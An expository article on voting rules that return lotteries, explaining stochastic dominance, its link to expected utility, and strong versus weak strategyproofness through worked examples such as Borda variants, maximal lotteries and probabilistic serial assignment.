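# Stochastic dominance and strategyproofness in voting rules that use lotteries

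## Voting rules that return lotteries, and the problem of defining a successful lie

In social choice theory, a probabilistic social choice function (PSCF) is a voting rule that returns a lottery. Voters rank the options, the rule assigns each option a probability of winning, and a random draw with those probabilities picks the winner. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. When the outcome is a lottery, whether a voter gains depends on how we compare one set of probabilities with another. The usual definition uses stochastic dominance, under which one lottery is at least as good as another for a voter if it gives at least as much probability to the voter's favourite, to the voter's top two together, and so on down the ranking.

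Voters choose among m alternatives, exactly one of which wins. Each of the n voters ranks the alternatives from best to worst, without ties unless ties are mentioned. A profile is the list of all n rankings. A lottery assigns each alternative a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. A lottery may assign the whole probability to one alternative. A probabilistic social choice function (PSCF) maps every possible profile to a lottery. Allan Gibbard (1977) calls a PSCF a "decision scheme" in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, and much of the later literature uses "social decision scheme".

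### Why chance enters voting

With two voters and two alternatives, a rule that must pick a single winner without using chance cannot treat both the voters and the alternatives equally. Suppose voter 1 prefers a to b, voter 2 prefers b to a, and the rule picks a. If we exchange the names of the alternatives on both ballots, a rule that treats the alternatives equally must pick b. But this exchange has the same effect as swapping the two voters' ballots, so a rule that treats the voters equally must still pick a. The same contradiction arises if the rule first picks b. Xia (2022) gives this short proof in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* and notes that it is so basic that it often passes as folklore. A lottery that gives each alternative probability 1/2 avoids the contradiction.

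The other ways of breaking the tie treat either the alternatives or the voters unequally. In *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, Bubboloni and Gori (2015) point out that a fixed order of priority among the alternatives favours some alternatives and that a casting vote favours one voter. In practice, many rules that are thought of as deterministic break ties by lot. In *Rolling the Dice*, Brandt (2017) observes this of several common rules. Gibbard had already argued that in such cases the system to study is the whole procedure, including the draw, and that its outcomes are lotteries.

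Equal treatment does not require a lottery for every electorate, however. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that if the rule must also never elect an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other one, a suitable rule without chance exists exactly when the number of voters n and m! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to the number of alternatives m) have no common divisor above 1. Two voters and three alternatives fail this test, since 2 divides 6. If one voter ranks a, b, c and the other ranks b, a, c, the symmetry between a and b rules out both as sole winner. That leaves only c, which the rule cannot elect because both voters rank it last. A committee of five choosing among three candidates could satisfy all these demands without a lottery, since 5 and 6 have no common divisor above 1.

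Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that pick a single winner from ranked ballots without chance. Every such rule has at most two possible winners, or has a dictator who always gets his or her favourite among the possible winners, or lets some voter in some profile gain by lying.

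*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) gives three reasons to worry about voters lying. Lies make it harder to find out which alternatives voters want. Theorists usually prove a rule's good properties by assuming honest ballots, so those properties may not hold when voters lie. And a rule that rewards lying favors voters who have the means to find out how others will vote and work out the best response. Letting the rule use chance is a natural way around the theorem.

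### Five voters, four rules

One profile will serve as the running example. Three voters rank a, b, c, and two voters rank b, c, a.

*Uniform random dictatorship* draws one voter, each with equal probability, and elects that voter's top alternative. Three of the five voters rank a first and two rank b first, so the lottery selects a with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5.

The next two rules use Borda scores. With three alternatives, each ballot gives 2 points to its first alternative, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. Here a gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, b gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and c gets 2 × 1 = 2. *Maximum Borda* randomizes only among the alternatives with the highest score, so b wins for certain. *Proportional Borda* gives each alternative a probability in proportion to its score: 6/15 for a, 7/15 for b and 2/15 for c.

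*Maximal lotteries* work from head-to-head majorities. Write M(x, y) for the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In the example M(a, b) = 1, M(a, c) = 1 and M(b, c) = 5. A lottery p is maximal if its expected margin against every alternative y is at least zero:

Σₓ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y.

The lottery that elects a for certain has margins 0, 1 and 1 against a, b and c, so it passes. Any other lottery q puts some probability on b or c, so its expected margin against a, −q(b) − q(c), is negative and it fails. The rule therefore returns a. The minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games guarantees that every profile has a maximal lottery. The maximal lottery is unique whenever an odd number of voters submit rankings without ties. With an even number there can be several, which is why Brandt lets a PSCF return a set of lotteries.

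| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Maximum Borda | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional Borda | 6/15 | 7/15 | 2/15 |
| Maximal lotteries | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the rules each elect a single alternative with certainty on this profile, but they elect different ones. A majority ranks a first, so a wins every head-to-head comparison. However, two voters rank a last and nobody ranks b last, which raises b's Borda score relative to a's.

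Four standard properties help distinguish the rules. A PSCF satisfies *anonymity* if its lottery stays the same when voters trade ballots. The lottery then depends only on how many voters submit each ranking, which in the example is three for one ranking and two for the other. A PSCF satisfies *neutrality* if renaming the alternatives renames the lottery in the same way. For example, if a and c are exchanged on all five ballots, uniform random dictatorship returns 3/5 c and 2/5 b. All four rules have both properties.

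*Ex post efficiency* requires that an alternative get probability 0 whenever another is at least as good for every voter and better for some voter. In the example, all five voters prefer b to c, so c must get probability 0. Proportional Borda is not ex post efficient because it gives c probability 2/15. The other three rules are ex post efficient when no ballot contains ties. This is easy to show for two of them. An alternative that every voter ranks below another is nobody's favourite, and it cannot have the highest Borda score because the other alternative scores more on every ballot.

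A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority comparisons. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it elects the Condorcet winner with probability 1 whenever one exists. In the example, a beats both b and c by three votes to two, so a is the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries elect a with probability 1, uniform random dictatorship with probability 3/5, proportional Borda with probability 6/15, and maximum Borda with probability 0.

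Whether a rule should randomize when it doesn't have to depends partly on what one wants from a vote. With only two alternatives, the four rules reduce to two. Uniform random dictatorship and proportional Borda both give each alternative a probability equal to its share of the votes, and the other two rules elect the majority's choice. Brandt gives the example of three voters who split two to one. Under the proportional rule, each majority voter gets their preferred alternative with probability 2/3 and the third voter does with probability 1/3, an average of 5/9. Majority rule raises the average to 2/3 but leaves the third voter with no chance.

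### When does a lie pay?

Some lies are easy to judge. Suppose one of the three voters who rank a, b, c submits a, c, b under maximum Borda. Then b loses a point and c gains one, so the scores become 6, 6 and 3, and a and b tie. If a fair coin breaks the tie, the lie has replaced a certain win for b with an even chance of a or b. The voter prefers a to b, so this is an improvement however strong or weak that preference is.

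Suppose now that the rule is maximal lotteries and that one of the three voters who submitted a, b, c really has the ranking c, a, b. If this voter had been honest, the profile would have had two ballots a, b, c, two ballots b, c, a and one ballot c, a, b. Then a beats b by three votes to two, b beats c by four to one, and c beats a by three to two, so there is no Condorcet winner. Brandt gives the unique maximal lottery as 3/5 a, 1/5 b and 1/5 c, whose expected margin against each of the three alternatives is zero. By submitting a, b, c instead, the voter produces the running profile and gets a for certain.

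The lie moves a 1/5 chance from c, the voter's favourite, and another 1/5 from b, the voter's least favourite, to a, which the voter ranks second. This ranking alone does not determine whether the voter gains.

Expected utility theory supplies the missing information. It represents a voter's preferences by a utility function u, which attaches a number to each alternative, and evaluates a lottery p by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

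u(p) = Σₓ p(x) · u(x).

The voter prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The zero point and unit of utility do not matter, so we can set u(c) = 1, u(b) = 0 and u(a) = t, where t is between 0 and 1. Voting honestly then gives the voter an average of 1/5 + 3t/5 and lying gives t, so lying is better for the voter exactly when t is greater than 1/2. A voter with t = 0.9, for whom a is nearly as good as c, goes from 0.74 to 0.9 by lying. A voter with t = 0.1 drops from 0.26 to 0.1.

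The number t can be understood through a construction by Frank Ramsey and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with holidays. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, places Bangkok three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Similarly, t is the chance of c (with b otherwise) that makes the voter indifferent between the lottery and getting a for certain. It describes a preference between lotteries, which a ballot that only ranks alternatives cannot express.

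A utility function is *consistent* with a ranking if it orders the alternatives exactly as the ranking does; in Gibbard's wording, the utility scale "fits" the ranking. Every t strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with c, a, b. Some lies help the voter for every such t, or hurt the voter for every such t. Under uniform random dictatorship, for example, the same false ballot would have changed the lottery from 2/5 a, 2/5 b and 1/5 c to 3/5 a and 2/5 b. This moves a probability of 1/5 from c to a, so the voter loses (1 − t)/5 in expected utility, which is positive for every consistent t. The lie under maximal lotteries is harder to classify because whether it helps the voter depends on t.

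Brandt doubts that asking voters for their utilities, or directly for their preferences over lotteries, would help much. A full set of preferences over lotteries may have no concise description, voters often do not know their own preferences, and the numbers they assign to alternatives when asked tend to be arbitrary. The theory therefore mostly keeps the ranked ballot and considers all utility functions consistent with each voter's ranking.

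A definition of manipulation must therefore settle whether to count lies on which those functions disagree. Gibbard counts a lie as a successful manipulation if it raises expected utility for at least one consistent utility function, so the false ballot under maximal lotteries counts. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) studies the more lenient convention, which counts a lie only if it raises expected utility for all of them, so the same ballot does not count. With three or more alternatives, random dictatorships, in which fixed probabilities determine whose favourite wins, are the only ex post efficient PSCFs that no voter can manipulate under Gibbard's convention.

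## Comparing two lotteries by stochastic dominance

Both conventions refer to all of the infinitely many utility functions consistent with a voter's ranking. Stochastic dominance lets us compare two lotteries without checking each function. We add up each lottery's probabilities from the top of the ranking downwards and compare the running totals, which takes only m − 1 comparisons for m alternatives.

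### Adding up from the top

Take one voter and number the alternatives in that voter's order, from 1 for the favourite to m for the least liked. For a lottery p, let P(k) be the total probability that p gives to the voter's top k alternatives. This is the chance that the winner will be at least as good for the voter as the alternative in place k. Let Q(k) be the same total for a lottery q. Then p *stochastically dominates* q for this voter if

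P(k) ≥ Q(k) for every k from 1 to m.

The dominance is *strict* if P(k) > Q(k) for at least one k. P(m) and Q(m) always equal 1, so the comparison depends only on the first m − 1 places. Two lotteries are *incomparable* if neither dominates the other.

For a voter with the ranking a, b, c, four lotteries have these totals:

| Lottery | P(1): a | P(2): a or b | P(3): a, b or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 a, 1/2 c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
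| 1/2 b, 1/2 c | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/3 a, 1/3 b, 1/3 c | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| b for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are Brandt's example of dominance. The lottery between a and c strictly dominates the lottery between b and c because it has a higher total in the first column and equal totals in the others. The last two rows are a pair that Brandt and Lederer use. They are incomparable because the uniform lottery has the higher total in the first column, 1/3 to 0, but the lower total in the second, 2/3 to 1.

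We can use the same sums to compare the lotteries before and after each lie in the running example. Under maximum Borda, a voter with the ranking a, b, c changed a certain win for b (totals 0, 1, 1) to an even chance of a or b (totals 1/2, 1, 1), so the lottery after the lie strictly dominates the honest one. Under uniform random dictatorship, a voter with the ranking c, a, b went from totals of 1/5, 3/5, 1 to totals of 0, 3/5, 1, so the honest lottery strictly dominates the one after the lie. Under maximal lotteries, the same voter went from 1/5, 4/5, 1 to 0, 1, 1, so the two lotteries are incomparable.

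We can also picture dominance by using one random number to run both lotteries. We draw r uniformly between 0 and 1, and each lottery elects the first alternative in the voter's order at which its running total reaches r. Each alternative then wins with its correct probability. If P(k) ≥ Q(k) for every k, then p's total reaches r at least as early as q's, so p's winner is at least as good for the voter whatever r is. In Brandt's example, a draw up to 1/2 elects a under one lottery and b under the other, and a draw above 1/2 elects c under both. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses shared draws in this way to show that such an upward shift benefits everyone whose utility rises with the outcome. Compared with b, the uniform lottery elects a better alternative when r is at most 1/3 and a worse one when r is above 2/3.

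### The link with expected utility

A lottery p dominates q for a voter exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q for every utility function consistent with the voter's ranking. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) remark in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* that this equivalence makes dominance an appealing way to compare lotteries. The equivalence has long been known, and its proof is short.

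Write u(k) for the utility of the alternative in place k. The ranking has no ties for now, so u(1) > u(2) > … > u(m). Think of these utilities as a staircase. The voter gets at least u(m) whoever wins. If the winner is among the top m − 1 alternatives, the voter also climbs the step from u(m) to u(m − 1), and so on up. In general the voter climbs the step of height u(k) − u(k + 1) exactly when the winner is among the top k, which happens with probability P(k). Expected utility is therefore

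u(p) = u(m) + Σₖ [u(k) − u(k + 1)] · P(k),

where k runs from 1 to m − 1. The same formula holds for q with Q in place of P. Subtracting one from the other gives

u(p) − u(q) = Σₖ [u(k) − u(k + 1)] · [P(k) − Q(k)].

In each term, the first bracket depends only on the utilities and is positive for every consistent utility function. The second bracket depends only on the lotteries and is never negative if p dominates q. In that case no term is negative, so u(p) ≥ u(q), which proves one direction.

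For the other direction, suppose that p does not dominate q. Then P(j) is smaller than Q(j) for some place j below m. Call the shortfall d = Q(j) − P(j). We now build a consistent utility function that gives q more, by making one step of the staircase much higher than the rest. Let the step between places j and j + 1 have height 1, and let every other step have height d/m. The term for j contributes −d to u(p) − u(q). Each of the other m − 2 terms contributes at most d/m, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Hence

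u(p) − u(q) ≤ −d + (m − 2) · d/m = −2d/m,

which is negative. So whenever dominance fails, some consistent utility function favours q. If no consistent function favours q, then p dominates q, and the proof is complete.

If p is the uniform lottery and q gives b for certain, p fails to dominate q at place 2, with a shortfall of 1/3. The construction puts a step of 1 between b and c and a step of 1/9 between a and b, so the utilities of a, b and c are 10/9, 1 and 0. The expected utility is 19/27, or about 0.70, under p and 1 under q.

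Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, prove the equivalence in much the same way, with utilities close to 1 for the top j alternatives and close to 0 for the rest. They wanted a computer to search for a voting rule with certain properties, and a few inequalities between sums of probabilities are easier to give a solver than a condition on infinitely many utility functions. The computer scientist Manuel Eberl later translated their result into Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. In *Verifying Randomised Social Choice*, he writes that he proved several equivalent versions of notions such as stochastic dominance, partly to be surer that the formal definitions matched the textbook ones. The proof library *Randomised Social Choice* includes the equivalence between the sums and the utilities.

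### When every consistent utility function gives strictly more

There is a strict version too: p strictly dominates q exactly when every consistent utility function gives p strictly more expected utility.

Suppose first that p strictly dominates q. Then no term in the formula for u(p) − u(q) is negative, and at least one second bracket is positive. The step that multiplies this bracket is also positive, because a consistent utility function never gives two differently ranked alternatives the same number. So u(p) > u(q). Conversely, suppose that u(p) > u(q) for every consistent utility function u. By the equivalence just proved, p dominates q. If all the totals P(k) and Q(k) were equal, every term would be zero and u(p) would equal u(q), contrary to assumption. So P(k) > Q(k) for some k, and the dominance is strict.

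It follows that a voter is never indifferent between a lottery and another that strictly dominates it. If p strictly dominates q, then p gives more expected utility for every consistent utility function, not just for some. *Theory Stochastic_Dominance*, the part of the Isabelle library that deals with these comparisons, proves this without the staircase formula. Suppose p dominates q, a consistent function u gives them equal expected utility, and another, v, gives p more. Subtracting a small enough multiple of v from u gives a function that still orders the alternatives correctly but gives q more expected utility than p, which contradicts the assumption that p dominates q.

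The strict version depends on how we define consistency. If a consistent utility function could assign equal numbers to a and b when the voter prefers a to b, then the even lottery between a and c could have the same expected utility as the even lottery between b and c. Strict dominance would then guarantee only that the voter's expected utility is no lower.

### Rankings with ties

A voter who is indifferent between some alternatives gives them the same utility, so shifting probability among them does not change the voter's expected utility. We therefore group tied alternatives and record the running total only after each complete group. With r groups, the formula for u(p) − u(q) has r − 1 terms, one for each step between neighbouring groups. Both proofs then work as before. Brandl and colleagues cover ties by requiring, for every alternative x, that p be at least as likely as q to elect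 an alternative at least as good as x. The alternatives at least as good as x include those tied with it.

Ties in a voter's preferences can make incomparable lotteries comparable. One example is the earlier pair, the uniform lottery and b for certain. If the voter likes a best and is indifferent between b and c, only the probability of a matters. That is 1/3 under the uniform lottery and 0 under b, so the uniform lottery strictly dominates. If instead the voter is indifferent between a and b and likes c least, only the probability of getting a or b matters. That is 2/3 under the uniform lottery and 1 under b, so b strictly dominates.

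Two different lotteries can also dominate each other when there are ties. For the voter who likes a best and ranks b and c equal, b for certain and c for certain have identical totals. If we broke the tie arbitrarily by ranking b above c, b would strictly dominate c, although the voter does not care which of them wins.

### Incomparable lotteries

In an example from Lederer, a voter prefers a to b and b to c. An honest ballot leads to the uniform lottery over the three, while a false one gets b elected for certain. Depending on the voter's utilities, which the ranking doesn't specify, the voter may prefer the honest ballot, prefer the false one, or be indifferent.

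| Utilities of a, b, c | Uniform lottery | b for certain | Better for the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 3, 1, 0 | 4/3 | 1 | uniform lottery |
| 3, 2, 0 | 5/3 | 2 | b for certain |

The staircase formula explains the pattern. Here it reduces to

u(uniform) − u(b) = 1/3 · [u(a) − u(b)] − 1/3 · [u(b) − u(c)],

so the uniform lottery is better exactly when the step from b up to a is higher than the step from c up to b. The ranking says that both steps are positive and nothing about which is higher.

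For every incomparable pair of lotteries p and q, one consistent utility function gives p the higher expected utility, another gives q the higher expected utility, and a third gives them the same. The one-big-step construction provides the first two. Any weighted average of those two is also consistent. As the weight shifts gradually from the first to the second, the expected utility of p minus that of q changes continuously from positive to negative, so it is zero for some weighted average.

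Incomparable pairs are common. If we pick a lottery over a, b and c at random, with every combination of probabilities equally likely, it has a 1/3 chance of strictly dominating the uniform lottery, a 1/3 chance of being strictly dominated by it, and a 1/3 chance of being incomparable with it. Electing a middle-ranked alternative for certain is comparable with even fewer lotteries. The Isabelle library includes a lemma that a lottery dominates electing x for certain only if every alternative the lottery might elect is at least as good as x, and another that electing x for certain dominates a lottery only if every such alternative is at most as good as x. So electing b for certain is incomparable with every lottery that gives both a and c a positive chance, however small. For example, a lottery with a 99% chance of a and a 1% chance of c does not dominate b, because a voter might only slightly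 prefer a to b and consider c far worse than both.

### Why some pairs have no order

Dominance is *transitive*, meaning that if p dominates q and q dominates a third lottery s, then p dominates s. At every place k, p's total is at least q's and q's is at least s's, so p's is at least s's. Without ties, two lotteries can dominate each other only if they are identical. *Dynamic Programming* calls dominance a partial order to sum up these facts.

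Stochastic dominance is not *complete*, meaning that some pairs of lotteries have no order. Two alternatives give only one total to compare, so the lottery with the higher chance of the voter's favourite dominates. With three or more alternatives there are at least two totals, and one lottery can be ahead on one and behind on another.

Incomparability is different from indifference. The uniform lottery is incomparable with b for certain, and Brandl and colleagues give 2/3 a, 1/3 c as another lottery that is. If both were as good as b, they would have to be as good as each other. But 2/3 a, 1/3 c strictly dominates the uniform lottery, since it moves a 1/3 chance from b to a and leaves the chance of c unchanged.

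### What dominance assumes about voters

Dominance needs no utility values and covers voters with any attitude to risk. A voter with utilities 3, 2 and 0 for a, b and c prefers b for certain to an even chance of a or c, since the expected utilities are 2 and 1.5. A voter with utilities 3, 1 and 0 prefers the gamble, by 1.5 to 1. Dominance does not rank these two lotteries, but any ranking it does make holds for both voters.

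Economists who study lotteries over money often also assume that people dislike risk. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) compares dominance with and without this assumption. Under first-order stochastic dominance, the kind described here, one lottery dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every increasing utility function. *Second-order* stochastic dominance requires this only for increasing functions that are also concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Because the condition covers fewer functions, it can rank more pairs of lotteries. But concavity depends on the distances between outcomes, and a ranked ballot gives only their order.

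The equivalence assumes that voters maximize expected utility. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) lists the conditions behind expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *Independence* requires that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a coin toss between p and some third lottery to a coin toss between q and that same lottery. In Brandt's example of dominance, the voter prefers a to b, so independence requires the voter to also prefer an even chance of a or c to an even chance of b or c.

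People often violate independence in experiments. The best-known case is the Allais paradox. In a common version, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11 · u($1m) to be more than 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.01 · u($0), and the second requires it to be less.

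Dominance, however, allows either choice in both pairs, because the lotteries in each pair are incomparable. In the first pair, the certain million has a lower chance of $5 million (0 against 10%) but a higher chance of at least $1 million (100% against 99%). In the second pair, the 11% lottery also has a lower chance of $5 million (0 against 10%) but a higher chance of at least $1 million (11% against 10%). The paradox is therefore a much stronger objection to expected utility than to dominance.

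Dominance can also be characterized using a wider class of preferences than expected utility. In *skew-symmetric bilinear* (SSB) utility theory, which Peter Fishburn developed, a function φ(p, q) measures how strongly someone prefers p to q, and φ(q, p) is the same number with the opposite sign. Such preferences need not satisfy independence or even transitivity. Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, report Fishburn's finding that p dominates q exactly when φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every consistent φ that is monotonic, meaning that a better alternative in the first position gives a higher number. Dominance is sufficient because, with q fixed, φ acts as an ordinary utility function for the first lottery. Dominance therefore implies φ(p, q) ≥ φ(q, q), and φ(q, q) is always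 zero.

Without monotonicity the result fails. Suppose a voter prefers a to b with strength 1, a to c with strength 1, and b to c with strength 3. To compare the even lottery between a and c with the even lottery between b and c, we average over the four possible pairs of winners and get (1 + 1 − 3 + 0)/4 = −1/4. The voter therefore prefers the lottery between b and c, even though the lottery between a and c strictly dominates it. This preference is strange because the voter gains more from having b instead of c than from having a instead of c, although a is better than b. But anyone who defends dominance for all voters has to rule it out.

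The incompleteness of dominance can be read in two ways. Eberl assumes that each voter has a utility function and that we know only the ranking. A voter may then clearly prefer one of two incomparable lotteries, but the ballot does not reveal this. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, the person choosing is instead unsure which utility function to rely on, and dominance captures the comparisons that he or she is confident about. Such a voter may not know whether lying to swap one lottery for an incomparable one would be worth it.

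## Gibbard's strategyproofness and the two stochastic dominance conditions

If a voter's lie changes the lottery and neither the new lottery nor the honest one stochastically dominates the other, some voters with the same true ranking would gain from the lie and others would lose. Under Gibbard's definition, every such case violates strategyproofness.

### One utility scale is enough

Gibbard says that a utility function, or "utility scale", *fits* a ranking if it is consistent with that ranking. A rule is *potentially manipulable* by a voter at a profile if, on some utility scale that fits the voter's true ranking, submitting some false ranking gives the voter a lottery with higher expected utility than submitting the true one, with all other ballots unchanged. A rule is *manipulable* if it is potentially manipulable by some voter at some profile, and *strategy-proof* otherwise.

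The word "potentially" matters because the definition concerns whether a person who gains by lying is logically possible, not whether such a person is likely to vote. A community chooses its voting rule before it knows who will vote or how strongly they will feel. If lying would benefit someone with even one fitting scale, the rule does not prevent a person with that scale from voting.

A lie can benefit a voter even if it changes the lottery very little. Suppose a lie raises the total probability of a voter's top two alternatives from 0.60 to 0.61. Following a construction in one of Gibbard's proofs, we give each of the top two a utility of at least 1 but less than 1.01, and every other alternative a utility of at least 0 but less than 0.01. The honest lottery then has an expected utility below 0.60 × 1.01 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.61. The lottery after the lie has an expected utility of at least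 0.61 × 1 = 0.61, so the voter gains by lying. This is true even if the lie also makes the voter's first choice much less likely to win, because this voter hardly cares which of the top two wins.

### The same condition in terms of dominance

Let R be the honest profile, R′ the profile after one voter's lie, and f(R) and f(R′) the lotteries that the rule returns. Gibbard's condition says that no profile, voter, lie and fitting scale together make the lie pay. Equivalently, for every profile, every voter, every lie and every utility function u consistent with the voter's true ranking,

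u(f(R)) ≥ u(f(R′)).

Each of these requirements begins with "for every", so we can take them in any order. We first fix the profile, the voter and the lie, and let only u vary. Then f(R) has at least as much expected utility as f(R′) for every consistent utility function exactly when f(R) stochastically dominates f(R′). A rule is therefore strategyproof in Gibbard's sense exactly when, for every profile and voter, the truthful lottery dominates the lottery from every lie. This condition is *strong SD-strategyproofness*. Cho (2013) remarks in *Probabilistic Assignment* that Gibbard in effect used stochastic dominance.

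We compute the running totals in the order of the voter's true ranking, even for the lottery that results from a false ballot, because a false ballot changes which lottery the voter receives but not the voter's preferences.

With three alternatives, checking the dominance version means comparing two totals for each of a voter's five possible lies. With 15 alternatives, a voter has more than a trillion possible lies. Cho proves that it is enough to check lies that swap two neighbours in the voter's true ranking, of which there are only 14 in this case for each voter at each profile.

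### The weaker definition

"The truth is always at least as good" and "no lie is ever better" are different conditions because stochastic dominance cannot compare some pairs of lotteries. Every lie has one of three results: the truthful lottery weakly dominates the lie's lottery, the lie's lottery strictly dominates the truthful one, or neither dominates the other.

| Result of the lie | Consistent utility functions for which the lie pays | Strong condition | Weak condition |
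|---|---|---|---|
| The truthful lottery dominates | none | allows it | allows it |
| The two lotteries are incomparable | some, but not all | forbids it | allows it |
| The lie's lottery strictly dominates | all | forbids it | forbids it |

A rule satisfies *weak SD-strategyproofness* if no voter can lie and get a lottery that strictly dominates the one from voting truthfully. Such a lie would give the voter higher expected utility under every utility function consistent with their true ranking, so they would need to know only that ranking and the two lotteries to see that lying is better.

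Every rule that meets the strong condition also meets the weak one, because if one lottery dominates another, the second cannot strictly dominate the first. The conditions can differ only when a rule uses chance and there are at least three alternatives. Any two lotteries over two alternatives can be compared, and when a rule doesn't use chance, a voter only has to compare certain winners, which a ranking always allows.

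### One lie of each kind

In the earlier profile, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Proportional Borda gives a, b and c probabilities of 6/15, 7/15 and 2/15. If one of the a, b, c voters instead reports a, c, b, then b loses a point and c gains one, so the probabilities become 6/15, 6/15 and 3/15. The chance of a stays at 6/15, while the chance of a or b falls from 13/15 to 12/15. The truthful lottery therefore strictly dominates the new one for voters who rank a, b, c, and the lie lowers the expected utility of each of them by one fifteenth of the difference between their utilities for b and c.

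We can check every lie under proportional Borda at once, instead of relying on one example. Every ballot over three alternatives gives out 2, 1 and 0 points, so the total is the same whatever the voter reports. An honest ballot gives 2 points to the voter's favourite and 3 to the top two together, and no ballot can give either more. Each running total of probability is therefore as high as the voter can make it. The same argument works for any number of alternatives, so proportional Borda meets the strong condition.

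The *Condorcet rule* elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws uniformly from all the alternatives. Take three voters:

- Voter 1 ranks a, b, c.
- Voter 2 ranks b, c, a.
- Voter 3 ranks c, a, b.

Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. There is no Condorcet winner, so each alternative has a 1/3 chance. If voter 1 reports b, a, c instead, b beats both a and c by two votes to one and wins for certain. These two lotteries are the incomparable pair that Lederer tests with three utility functions. Voter 1 gains from the lie only if b's utility is more than halfway from c's to a's, so the lie shows that the rule violates the strong condition but not that it violates the weak one.

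Voter 1 has four other lies. Reporting b, c, a also elects b for certain. Reporting a, c, b; c, a, b; or c, b, a makes c the Condorcet winner, which is the worst result for this voter. Voter 1 can therefore obtain only the uniform lottery, b for certain or c for certain. Neither certain outcome dominates the uniform lottery, so no lie by voter 1 at this profile breaks the weak condition. Brandt and Lederer prove that the Condorcet rule meets the weak condition at every profile without ties in the ballots.

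The third kind of lie appeared earlier under maximum Borda, when a voter with the ranking a, b, c in the five-voter profile reports a, c, b. The lie changes a certain win for b into an even chance of a or b. The new lottery strictly dominates the truthful one, and every voter with this ranking gains half the difference in utility between a and b. Maximum Borda with even tie-breaking therefore fails both conditions.

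### Where the weak condition comes from

Brandt traces the weak condition to Postlewaite and Schmeidler (1986), *Strategic behaviour and a notion of ex ante efficiency*. They use strict dominance to define a *straightforward* rule. Their main theorem is that no straightforward rule is efficient ex ante. They judge ex ante efficiency before anyone knows the profile, using probabilities for the profiles that might arise. The University of Illinois had already issued the work as a working paper, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (1979), *Strategic behavior and a notion of ex ante efficiency*, two years after Gibbard's article.

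The condition became widely known through *random assignment*, in which each of several people ranks a set of objects, such as rooms in a student residence, and a lottery gives each person one object. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, compare two methods. Under *random priority*, people take turns in random order and each takes the best object left. This method meets the strong condition, but sometimes everyone would prefer a different division of the probabilities. Their new method, *probabilistic serial*, avoids that inefficiency but fails the strong condition. They prove that no method can combine this kind of efficiency with strong strategyproofness and equal treatment of people who submit the same ranking. They therefore needed a weaker condition to describe what probabilistic serial still achieves.

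Probabilistic serial treats each object as one unit of probability. From time 0, everyone claims shares of their favourite object at the same speed. When an object runs out, the people claiming it move to their next choice that is still available. At time 1, each person's shares add up to 1, and each share is the probability that the person receives that object.

Suppose persons 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c and person 3 ranks them b, c, a. If everyone reports their ranking honestly, persons 1 and 2 use up a at time 1/2, and by then person 3 has claimed half of b. All three share the other half of b until time 2/3, and then share c. Person 1 ends up with 1/2 a, 1/6 b and 1/3 c.

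If person 1 reports b, a, c instead, persons 1 and 3 use up b at time 1/2, when person 2 has claimed only half of a. Person 3 then moves on to c, while persons 1 and 2 share the rest of a until time 3/4. Person 1 gets 1/4 a, 1/2 b and 1/4 c. The chance of person 1's favourite, a, drops from 1/2 to 1/4, but the chance of getting a or b rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Neither lottery stochastically dominates the other, and the lie benefits person 1 only if their utility for b is more than three quarters of the way from their utility for c to their utility for a.

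Under probabilistic serial, no lie produces a lottery that strictly dominates the truthful one. Balbuzanov summarizes Bogomolnaia and Moulin's argument for this in *Convex Strategyproofness with an Application to the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism*. A lie can never raise a person's chance of getting their favourite object. If it leaves that chance unchanged, it cannot raise the chance of getting their second choice, and so on down the ranking. A strictly dominating lottery would have to give more probability to the highest-ranked object on which the two lotteries differ, which a lie cannot do.

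### The case for each condition

Under the strong condition, voting honestly is a dominant strategy whatever the voters' exact utilities are. Voters need not guess how others will vote, or work out whether their second choice is nearly as good as their first or barely better than their last. Brandt and Lederer say the strong condition is prevalent in the literature because of this guarantee.

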